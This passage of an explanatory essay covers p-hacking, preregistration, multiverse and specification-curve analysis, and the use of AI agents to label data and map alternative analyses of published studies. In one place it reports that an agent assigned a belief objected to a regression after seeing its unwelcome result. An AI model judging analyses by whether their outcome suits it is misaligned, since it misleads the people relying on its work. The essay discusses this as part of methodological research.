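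Another option is to register a plan for data that do not exist yet, such as next year's exam scores. New data remove the effect of chance in the old sample, but some specifications will still consistently give more favorable results than others. If leaving out family income always makes tutoring look better, an analyst who searches this year's data for a favorable result will find that specification, and it will make tutoring look better again next year. Reviewers would have to notice that the plan does not control for family income.

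Researchers can also disclose what they did before registering. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes a template for reporting how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts is not misconduct, but it means the registered prompt may have been chosen for the results it gave. Without a log to check the disclosure against, readers have to trust the researchers.

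### When a language model produces the data

Researchers increasingly have language models label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. A model might read sentences from party manifestos and mark each as economically left- or right-wing. Choosing the model, prompt and settings gives the researcher extra flexibility, and these choices affect the data before any statistical analysis begins.

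Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from social science, with five to seven prompts per task. All the tasks already had reference labels, mostly from people. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the reference labels with the one from each model and prompt.

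When the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. When the reference labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination gave a nonsignificant result in 98.1% of cases, and at least one gave a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. These figures again reflect a search through many combinations, between 90 and 126 per task. Searching only the seven best models still allowed a false positive in 69.7% of cases.

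Honest researchers were also at risk. A combination chosen without looking at the results led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with the smallest, counting missed differences as well as false ones. The best models included GPT-4o, which is now far out of date. Newer models should label more accurately, but accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time, possibly because a model's few mistakes can fall mostly on one side of the comparison.

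Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every combination and reporting all the results. That makes it harder to choose whichever result persuades, but the texts and models usually exist already, so a researcher can still try the combinations before registering.

### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this, based on the fact that a new model can label the texts even if the texts are old.

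1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, trying as many prompts as necessary.
2. The researcher preregisters the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

Nobody can search for a prompt that misleads an unreleased model, and a prompt that misleads one model often fails to mislead the next. The rule for which new models qualify has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might list the model families, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers.

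Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. None should have been, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The people who kept the diaries received no treatment between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 setups, which differed in prompt, settings and the number of items per request, on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a setup produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it produced one again on the next model released.

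| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects found | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked by the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Blocked in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

For the last row, Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to produce one on the new model. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%.

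The diary result of 72.7% is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so chance alone would block about 69% of the false effects. Thomas and colleagues point out that statistical significance would require about 59%. Only two results in their data reached that level, both from the same model, and neither recurred on the next model. Most of the 44 false effects were therefore probably noise that any new measurement would have removed.

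The peer reviews are a better test. About 12% of all usable results there passed the 3% mark, compared with 26% of results from setups that had passed it on the previous model. Choosing a setup that had worked on an old model therefore gave a researcher some advantage on the new one, although most attempts failed.

The protocol held up reasonably well against a researcher who tries to beat it. The next model still blocked at least 60% of false effects when the researcher registered the setup with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the setup that had worked most often across all models so far. It blocked at least half when only one company's models were eligible, though some of those comparisons involved very few cases. Thomas and colleagues also added real effects to the diary data, and the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model. A researcher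 who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

Using a newer model without committing to it would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one of the 11 setups, and a researcher free to search could have tried many more.

A researcher could still register many setups privately and publish only the one that works. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public. The evidence is also limited to two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

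A more basic limit is that the protocol replaces the model but keeps the same texts. Suppose a researcher searches the diaries for a subgroup in which the second day happened to be lower in calories, and finds one among people who mention coffee. A new model that labels the diaries correctly will reproduce the pattern, because it arose by chance in the sample, not from labeling errors. Waiting for a new model does not help at all with data that no language model produces, such as the district's exam scores.

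### Exploration and fragile results

Critics such as Szollosi and colleagues (2020) worry that preregistration discourages exploration and puts statistical procedure ahead of good theory. According to Maziarz's summary in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), they argue that a result is credible because a theory explains the phenomenon well, not because someone used a significance test correctly, and that psychologists should therefore work on making better predictions.

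Preregistration allows exploration as long as authors label it. In a registered report, researchers can add analyses they thought of later, and 45 of the 98 studies in the parapsychology registry were registered as exploratory. Better theory does not remove the need for a fair test, because an author with 729 specifications to choose from can find support for a good theory or a bad one. Maziarz cites Daniël Lakens's reply that preregistration lets others judge whether a test could have proved the prediction wrong.

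Brodeur and colleagues raise the more practical concern that a thorough plan takes a lot of time, which is hardest on researchers with little money or help. AI analysts could reduce that time by listing the choices an analysis involves before anyone makes them.

The other objection is that a different reasonable specification might have reversed the result, even if the one used was fixed in advance. Maziarz argues that even perfect plans would not solve this, because journals reward results that differ from published ones, which gives teams a reason to register whichever defensible design is likely to contradict earlier work. This "pre-hacking", as Maziarz calls it, could produce a literature of flawlessly preregistered studies that disagree with one another.

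Preregistration stops the author from selecting among results, so the p-value is correct for the specification in the plan. It isn't meant to show that the result is robust, and readers still have to ask whether other specifications would give similar results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows researchers to commit to a whole set of specifications instead of one. The school district could promise to run all 729 and publish every estimate, which would leave it nothing to select. It would also have to decide in advance how to draw a single conclusion from those estimates.

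## Reporting every reasonable analysis

If the school district ran all 729 specifications of the tutoring data and published every estimate, it would be doing a *multiverse analysis*, which means running every specification the analyst considers reasonable and reporting all the results. A skeptical reader who has the data can do the same for somebody else's paper. This doesn't require knowing how many specifications the original author tried, as Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, because a multiverse covers the analyses an author could have run.

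### From extreme bounds to whole distributions

When Leamer studied the death penalty, he compared the highest and lowest estimates that each imaginary researcher could reach. Economists turned this *extreme bounds analysis* into a test, which Ross Levine and David Renelt applied in 1992 to variables that earlier papers had linked to a country's economic growth. They estimated the effect of each variable many times, controlling for different combinations of the others. If regression $j$ gives an estimate $\hat\beta_j$ with standard error $\hat\sigma_j$, the bounds are

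$$\text{lower}=\min_j(\hat\beta_j-2\hat\sigma_j),\qquad \text{upper}=\max_j(\hat\beta_j+2\hat\sigma_j)$$

A variable counts as robust only if both bounds are on the same side of zero. Levine and Renelt found few or no robust variables.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (published as "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions"), objected that hardly any variable could pass the test, because one contrary regression among thousands is enough to fail it. He ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, and 58 of the variables failed. A country's initial income also failed, although it was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions.

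Sala-i-Martin proposed using the whole distribution of estimates instead of its two ends. For each regression, he calculated how much of the bell curve around the estimate lay on one side of zero, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better. By this measure, 21 of the 59 variables passed at the 95% level. But the result depended partly on the weights. The number of revolutions and coups was significant in only 3% of its regressions, and it failed when all regressions were weighted equally. It passed under the original weights because a few regressions that fit well received nearly all the weight.

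### How to build a multiverse

Extreme bounds analysis varied only the control variables. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, extended the idea to the choices researchers make when they prepare data, and named the method multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, covered every kind of choice and added a statistical test. A *specification curve* is a chart that orders the estimates from many specifications by size and shows the choices behind each.

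The procedure has five steps:

1. List the choices that lead from the raw data to an estimate, and the defensible options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way.
3. Drop combinations that are invalid, contradict themselves or merely repeat another.
4. Run all the rest, or a random few thousand if there are too many.
5. Show every estimate together with the choices that produced it.

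The third step can remove a large part of the set. Steegen et al. reanalyzed a study of women's menstrual cycles in which five choices gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some of these used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their cycles. Dropping these inconsistent combinations left 120. Specifications can also merely repeat each other, as when one takes the logarithm of $x+1$ and another takes the logarithm of $x+1.1$.

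### Eight specifications of the tutoring data

Suppose the district considers only three choices with two options each. The table is a small specification curve in text form, with made-up estimates.

| Estimate (points) | 95% interval | Sessions required | Pupils who missed the exam | Controls for family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 | 5 | Leave out | No |
| 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.7 | 5 | Fill in | No |
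| 1.7 | −0.1 to 3.5 | 1 | Leave out | No |
| 1.5 | −0.3 to 3.3 | 1 | Fill in | No |
| 0.9 | −0.9 to 2.7 | 5 | Leave out | Yes |
| 0.7 | −1.1 to 2.5 | 5 | Fill in | Yes |
| 0.5 | −1.3 to 2.3 | 1 | Leave out | Yes |
| 0.3 | −1.5 to 2.1 | 1 | Fill in | Yes |

All eight estimates are positive, but only two are significant. Someone who wanted to promote tutoring would report only the top row, but the full table shows that it is the most favorable of the eight.

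The last three columns show why the estimates differ. Controlling for family income lowers the estimate by 1.2 points on average, while requiring five sessions raises it by 0.4 and leaving out absent pupils raises it by 0.2. The district therefore has little reason to argue about absent pupils. It needs to decide whether to control for income, and it can't do that by counting the specifications on each side.

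### A finding that depended on the specification

The study of menstrual cycles, by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013), reported that at fertile times of the month single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious, with similar patterns in political attitudes. Steegen et al. reran the analyses using different ways to define the fertile days, estimate the start of the next period and decide who counted as being in a relationship, along with different rules for excluding participants. Most of these options came from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so the original team would have had little reason to call them unreasonable.

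| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Social political attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Preferred presidential candidate | 0.004 | 46% |
| Preferred candidate for a donation | 0.002 | 57% |

In the first study, the original result looked like reasonably good evidence, but only 6% of the specifications reproduced it, about the share that would be significant on average if fertility had no effect. Steegen et al. concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously.

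For social attitudes, most of the variation in results came from how Steegen et al. classified women who gave the ambiguous answer "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was significant in nearly every specification that counted these women as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship.

These percentages don't prove that fertility has no effect. Some specifications excluded many of the women, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect. Steegen et al. described their method as a way to make research more transparent, not as a formal test, and set no threshold for calling a result robust.

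### Testing all the specifications together

Simonsohn and colleagues did want a formal test. They demonstrated one on the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, which differed, for example, in which storms they included and how they measured femininity. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 37 were statistically significant.

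To find out whether results like these could arise by chance, they did the following:

1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths disappears while everything else in the data stays the same.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as extreme as the real data.

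In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant. The p-value for the whole curve is therefore 425/500, or 0.85, so the real names produced no more significant results than random ones typically did.

Counting significant specifications is not enough, because they all use the same data and tend to be right or wrong together. Counting how many estimates are positive or negative has the same problem. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.9, if tutoring had no effect, the estimates from eight specifications would all have the same sign about 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% if they were independent.

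Simonsohn and colleagues also applied the test to a field experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. They calculated three p-values for each finding, one each for the median estimate, the share of estimates with the predicted sign, and the share with both the predicted sign and a significant result.

| Finding | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
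|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Distinctively Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.03) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

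Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates had the predicted sign, but shuffling the names produced a result that lopsided about 16% of the time. In the last row, 13 of 90 specifications were significant, which was also compatible with no effect, even though it is almost three times the 5% that chance would produce on average. The test still leaves the author a choice of summary. In the same row, the median gives a p-value of 0.03 and the other two summaries are far from significant, so an author who wanted a significant result could report only the median.

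The joint test's hypothesis is that the effect is zero in every specification. Rejecting it means that the results as a whole are hard to explain by chance, but not that any particular estimate is correct or that the effect is causal. If some specifications leave out an important control, such as family income, the test can reject the hypothesis even if tutoring does nothing.

Shuffling is exact only when any unit could have received any label, as with randomly assigned names. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend *bootstrapping*, which draws new samples from the existing records. Bootstrapping accounts for chance variation but does not remove the bias caused by leaving out a control variable.

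### Choosing the set to persuade

A persuader who has to publish a multiverse can still choose what goes into it. From the eight tutoring specifications, an enthusiast could rule out controlling for income and publish four estimates that average 1.8 points. An opponent could insist on controlling for income and publish four that average 0.6, none of them significant. Both reports would appear thorough. McAleer and Pagan raised this objection to Leamer's extreme bounds in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, arguing that the method was arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting.

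The original six choices allow much more of this. If the author must keep at least two of the three options for each choice, there are four ways to make each selection. The author can therefore pick from 4⁶ = 4,096 different sets, each with at least 64 specifications. Once the author has all 729 estimates, comparing those sets takes almost no effort.

Such a search can have a large effect. If the three options for each choice shift the estimate by equal steps, and the shifts add up, then dropping the least favorable option for every choice raises the average estimate half as much as reporting only the most favorable specification would. An author who does this can still present a chart that looks like full disclosure.

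A dispute about teenagers' use of digital technology shows how far two multiverse analyses can differ. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link between digital technology and adolescents' well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) questioned some of their analytic choices, built their own curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link. According to Rohrer and colleagues, the second analysis looked specifically at girls and social media, so the disagreement was partly about which question to ask, not just how to answer it.

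Rohrer has used a specification curve to persuade readers, in work that found hardly any effect of birth order on personality. She and her co-authors warn that researchers may leave out a multiverse analysis that does not support their conclusion, just as they do with an inconvenient robustness check. They add that the number of analyses can create a false sense of certainty, and that a critic can critique one analysis in detail but not hundreds.

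Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can decide which specifications are reasonable, and that experts will disagree. But they argue that it is harder to cherry-pick a whole set of analyses unnoticed than a single one. A reader who sees that no specification controls for income, for example, can ask why. Authors can also preregister the entire set.

They also argue that a specification curve can sometimes make a disagreement irrelevant. Four published critiques of the hurricane study had objected to its choice of storms and its treatment of property damage. The curve showed that even with the original team's decisions on both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant. Readers could therefore judge the finding fragile without deciding who was right about the storms or the damage.

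### When weak specifications outnumber good ones

A multiverse can also hide a real effect. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out that specifications containing inferior options quickly outnumber the rest. If an analysis has five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one specification in 32 uses the better option throughout. With three options each, only one in 243 does.

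They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation directly increased depression, with a standardized effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly, and one of them was poor. A mechanical multiverse combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of controls and four rules for extreme values, for 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant. A reader would probably have concluded there was no effect.

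Del Giudice and Gangestad then examined each choice before including it. They dropped the single markers because a combination of several measures inflammation better. They also dropped sets of controls that did not suit the question. Six specifications remained, about 0.5% of the original set. All six gave significant estimates, from 0.14 to 0.16. These fall short of 0.20 mainly because the markers are imperfect.

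The dispute over teenagers may involve the same problem. Orben and Przybylski measured well-being partly with single questions and small groups of questions taken from longer questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores was signal rather than noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate a reliability of 0.14 for a single question. Observed correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so a single question would show only about 42% of the correlation that the full questionnaire would. The multiverse included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures, and they would have pulled its typical estimate toward zero.

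In 2004, Hendry and Krolzig made a more radical objection to Sala-i-Martin's millions of regressions. In *We Ran One Regression*, they argued that economists need only one, which starts with all the candidate variables and drops the unnecessary ones by a systematic procedure. The analysis took them 15 minutes. But researchers must still use judgment to choose the variables and the procedure, and readers again see only one result.

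### Different controls answer different questions

The most damaging flaw in the simulated multiverse was controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else, such as depression, must be making them tired. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative link that offsets the real positive one.

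In other cases, both specifications are valid but measure different things. Tutoring may raise scores partly by getting pupils to do more homework. An analysis that controls for homework estimates only tutoring's other effects on scores, while an analysis without that control estimates the total effect. The two estimates should differ, and the difference is not evidence about whether the finding is robust. Simonsohn and colleagues have advised against treating different sets of controls as robustness tests, although their hurricane example included several.

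Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before running any analyses. If the options are about equally good and answer the same question, they belong in one multiverse. If one option is better, the analyst should use only that one. If nobody knows which is better, the analyst should build a separate multiverse for each and compare them.

In real research, it might be unclear whether fatigue results from depression or is a step by which inflammation causes depression. A multiverse of analyses that left out fatigue had a median estimate of 0.15, and one that controlled for it had a median of −0.02. The data fit both accounts equally well, so only further evidence or better theory could decide between them.

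This approach gives authors more control over the set of specifications, which could make it easier to choose the ones that persuade. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that authors must publish evidence or theoretical reasons for each decision, so readers can check them. Rohrer and colleagues are less confident. They expect uncertain cases to be common, and without preregistration, researchers may decide that two options are equivalent only after seeing whether that helps their conclusion.

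Separating the questions can greatly reduce the apparent disagreement. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the 29-team soccer study, where the spread of results shrank considerably when the researchers kept only analyses that plausibly had the same estimand. They also cite Auspurg (2025), who found that much of the variation in a large set of political science multiverses came from models that no longer made sense once the estimand was clear.

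### Why the majority can be wrong

The number of specifications behind each answer in a multiverse depends on how the analyst wrote the list of options, so the most common answer is not necessarily the most likely one. Readers tend to assume that it is, a mistake that researchers who study multiverse charts call the "illusion of probability".

In the tutoring example, half of the eight specifications control for family income. Suppose the district adds two more sets of controls, last year's score with age and last year's score with class size, and adding age or class size doesn't change the estimates. There are now 16 specifications, and 12 of them don't control for income. The average estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.5 points, although nobody has collected new data or improved the analysis.

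The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however few specifications produce it. This avoids counting specifications as votes, but it brings back the problem of extreme bounds, since one doubtful specification can make any conclusion seem uncertain. It works only when the set is small enough that someone has examined every specification in it.

*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes two ways of reading a multiverse. An *estimate-centric* reading draws a conclusion about the effect from the distribution of estimates, as the joint test does. A *specification-centric* reading uses the distribution to learn which choices change the answer. Scholars tend to favor the second reading, according to *IPMAN*, but the usual charts do not support it well. Gao and Xiao, whose AI agents build specification curves for published papers, mark beneath each curve only the three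 choices that most often overturn the result.

Statisticians are also trying to make conclusions about the effect more reliable. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes methods that weight or average the models, drop those that predict badly, or correct for the number of specifications so that an author can make claims about individual ones. None of these methods can detect an important specification that the analyst left out.

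For the tutoring data, a useful report would give two ranges, 0.3 to 0.9 points with the control for income and 1.5 to 2.1 without it, and explain why income matters. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for researchers in several disciplines, observes that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Better theory or measurement can remove some of these choices, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. In the research on menstrual cycles, a clearer question about relationships would have cut the specifications from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second.

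## Using AI to map the analyses that were not reported

A published multiverse contains only the specifications its author thought of and chose to include. A reader who has the data can now use AI agents to produce an independent set and see where the author's result falls within it. There are two main ways to do this. Miao and colleagues have many agents analyze the data, then pool every analysis the agents try. Gao and Xiao have one agent list the possible choices, while others judge those choices, run the analyses and check the work.

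### The Agentic Bootstrap

Ordinary bootstrapping resamples the data, while the *Agentic Bootstrap* keeps the data fixed and draws new analyses. Miao and colleagues applied it to the question of whether immigration affects support for welfare programs:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposite beliefs about the question, plus one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents take each role and run the ten-round search described earlier, logging every specification.
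3. Other agents critique the specifications, repair faulty calculations of uncertainty and reject any specification with a serious error.
4. The specifications that pass become the reference set, and the researchers locate the reported result within it.

The opposing beliefs broaden the set of analyses, because agents with no stated belief might never try some that a committed researcher would.

The 60 agents logged about 6,000 specifications for about $100 in total, and 4,392 of them passed. The estimate was negative in 71% of them. In the median specification, a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in support for welfare.

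Miao and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict the sign of an estimate from the choices behind it. Given one positive and one negative estimate, the model correctly identified the positive one about 92% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because near-identical specifications from one agent could appear in both the training and the test data. Even so, the reference set shows which choices tend to produce which answer, so it could help a persuader as well as a critic.

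### The m-value

The *m-value* measures how unusual a reported result is within the reference set. Let $t_0$ be the reported result, and let $T(A)$ be the result of applying analysis $A$ to the same data. If $A$ is drawn at random from the reference set, the two-sided m-value is

$$m=2\min\{\Pr[T(A)\le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A)\ge t_0]\}$$

An m-value measures how often another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result as extreme as the one reported. It makes no assumption about whether the effect exists, unlike a p-value, which measures how often new data analyzed the same way would give a result that extreme if there were no effect.

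Suppose agents produce 1,000 acceptable specifications of the tutoring data, and 12 of them give an estimate at least as high as the school district's reported 2.1 points. The share in that direction is 0.012, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.024. If the district had picked its specification at random from the 1,000, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues suggest reading the two values together:

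| | High m-value | Low m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low p-value | Robust signal | Analysis-fragile |
| High p-value | No effect | Inconsistent |

The term "robust signal" is too strong. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the reference set had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9. With a cutoff of 0.05 for both values, z-scores of −4 and 2.5 would both count as robust signals, although they point in opposite directions. A high m-value means only that a result is not unusual for the dataset, and this can be true of conflicting results.

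### Human results in the agents' distribution

The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single specification. A typical report would give readers only the interval from one specification.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported on the same question.

| | Human specifications | Comparison |
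|---|---|---|
| All results with m below 0.05 | 13.5% | 5% if drawn at random from the agents' set |
| All results with m below 0.01 | 1.8% | 1% if drawn at random from the agents' set |
| Significant results with m below 0.05 | 40% | 16.7% of the agents' significant results |

The last comparison uses 16.7% instead of 5% because significant results are by definition more extreme than average. One human specification had a z-score of −12.2, which corresponds to a p-value far below one in a trillion, but its m-value was 0.03. A result that sampling chance is very unlikely to produce can still be unusual among the analyses of the same sample.

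Miao and colleagues consider the excess of extreme results consistent with substantial selective reporting, but their figures also suggest another explanation. Results outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 are all significant. If they make up 13.5% of all human results and 40% of the significant ones, about 34% of the human results were significant. The same calculation gives 30% for the agents. A search for significance should mainly increase the share of significant results, but that share was only slightly higher for people than for agents. The human results differed mainly in how extreme the significant ones were.

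Differences in standard errors could have caused this. Everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same value for immigration, so an analysis that treats some 150,000 respondents as independent can produce a very large z-score. Agents checked the reference specifications for such errors and fixed them where needed, while human specifications needed only a usable z-score to be included. Some human results may therefore be extreme because of a mistake, not because anyone selected them. Reviewing the human specifications in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

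The human teams also reported an average of about 21 specifications each. They may have left others out, but they were not each choosing a single result to report.

### How the reference set shapes the m-value

An m-value is only as good as the set of analyses used to calculate it, and changing that set can change the m-value even when the data and the reported result stay the same. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 tutoring specifications control for family income, and the 12 highest estimates all come from the other 500. If the reviewer rejects every specification that controls for income, the m-value of the district's result doubles from 0.024 to 0.048. If the reviewer instead rejects every specification that doesn't control for income, no remaining estimate is as high as the district's, and the m-value falls to zero.

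About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. The other 80% used a type that at least one agent had also used, but could still differ in the sample, controls or outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar gap on the same question. A quarter of their human teams used models with separate levels for people and for each country in each year, compared with 5% of Claude Code's runs and none of Codex's. If such models tend to give higher or lower estimates, a sound human result could look extreme only because the agents used a narrower range of models.

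Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex to see whether the m-values depended on the agent. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93, but much of that correlation is built in, because both sets rank the same human z-scores and, on either side of the middle, a more extreme z-score always gets a smaller m-value.

For 93% of the human results, the two sets also agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. This is better evidence, although two sets that each flagged 13.5% of results at random would agree 77% of the time. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's specifications were more similar to Codex's than either agent's were to people's, so agreement between the two agents cannot rule out a gap they share.

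A large number of specifications can also make an m-value look more precise than it is. If the 1,000 tutoring specifications were independent draws, the margin of error would put the m-value of 0.024 between about 0.01 and 0.04. But suppose ten agents ran 100 specifications each, and whether a specification is extreme has a correlation of 0.2 between specifications from the same agent. The 1,000 specifications would then give only as much precision as about 48 independent ones, and the m-value could be anything from nearly zero to almost 0.09. Miao and colleagues allow for this correlation by resampling whole runs instead of single specifications. Adding agents improves precision more than asking each agent for more specifications.

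### When the unusual analysis is the better one

A small m-value does not prove that the author selected the result. If only 12 of the 1,000 tutoring specifications measure attendance correctly, and correct measurement reveals a larger effect, the best analyses will all have small m-values. Good analyses were even rarer in a simulation by Del Giudice and Gangestad, where only six of 1,216 specifications were well designed. The reviewers in the Agentic Bootstrap remove specifications with serious errors but keep those that are merely worse than the alternatives.

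A large m-value does not rule out bias or selective reporting either. If most specifications leave out an important control, a typical result will share their bias. A persuader can also search for the most favorable result with an m-value above 0.05. On the immigration data, that threshold would let a campaigner on either side report a significant result.

An author could even adjust the reference set by trying different beliefs, models or reviewers until the m-value looks favorable. Miao and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting the whole procedure, though they acknowledge that updates to language models will make it hard to repeat exactly. An m-value calculated by the person who reported the result deserves less trust than one calculated by someone with no stake in it.

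### Agentic multiverse analysis

The pooled specifications in the Agentic Bootstrap include many near-duplicates. Gao and Xiao had the same problem in their stock-market experiment, where 150 agents kept rediscovering the same few choices. Their *agentic multiverse analysis* has an agent write out the choices once:

1. An agent drafts a file stating the paper's main claim, and a person reviews it. Another agent then reproduces the main estimate from the authors' data.
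2. A third agent lists the choices a competent researcher would face and the plausible options for each, including options it suspects are wrong.
3. A separate agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, selects the four to eight choices that matter most, and decides how to calculate the p-values.
4. Another agent writes and runs a program that estimates the chosen combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them.
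5. A reviewer checks the program against the list and the data. Nobody reads the results until another agent has fixed every critical error.
6. The last agents compare the results with what the authors wrote, and a program produces the numbers in the report.

The main protection is that the agent judges the options before anyone has estimated an alternative, so it cannot reject one because of its result. In the experiment on beliefs, by contrast, a pro-immigration agent objected to a simple regression after seeing its unwelcome result. The agent judging the options here could still guess which way an option would push the estimate.

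Agents reviewing other agents' work also found five critical errors and about 40 other major ones across ten papers. Some would have produced plausible numbers. For example, one agent had described an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test, and another had designed a check for false effects that was contaminated by the real effect.

### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao tested the method on ten studies from a leading management journal and kept the papers anonymous. They picked three while building the system, drew five at random from one year, and chose two for their topics, so the ten are not a representative sample. The agents reproduced the original estimates in every case, then ran 1,755 specifications, which took a median of 3.2 hours per paper.

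The table shows how often the alternative specifications agreed with the published result. "Treatment" means the policy or event whose effect the paper studied, and "significant" means a p-value below 0.05. The second model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the whole process without seeing the first set of results.

| Paper | Same direction | Same direction and significant | Same direction and significant, second model | Main issue |
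|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% | Controls measured after the treatment |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% | Standard errors that ignored how treatment was assigned |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% | Standard errors that ignored how treatment was assigned |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | 0% | How to calculate p-values |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Not reported | A subsample selected after the treatment |
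| E | 22% | 0% | 0% | Comparisons with units already treated |
| F, main design | 100% | 67% | Not tested | How to model the treatment |
| F, second design | 68% | 20% | Not comparable | How to model the treatment |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% | Data cleaning, and few treated groups |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% | Which significance test to use |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% | A trend that began before the treatment |
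| J | 93% | 47% | 0% | An apparent effect before the treatment |

In nine of the ten papers, most specifications agreed with the direction of the main result, but most also found it significant in only two, D and F. The other eight results could still be true. Suppose a real effect is 2.8 times its standard error under the best specification, which would make it significant in 80% of samples. A defensible but noisier measure that raises the standard error by half would make it significant in only 46%.

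Some of the lost significance came from correcting an error. Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas, but it calculated standard errors as if smaller units within those areas were independent. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15 without changing the estimate. In three papers, the agent that judged the options rated one of the paper's own main choices invalid. A low percentage in the table can therefore mean that the published analysis was flawed, rather than one favorable choice among many sound ones.

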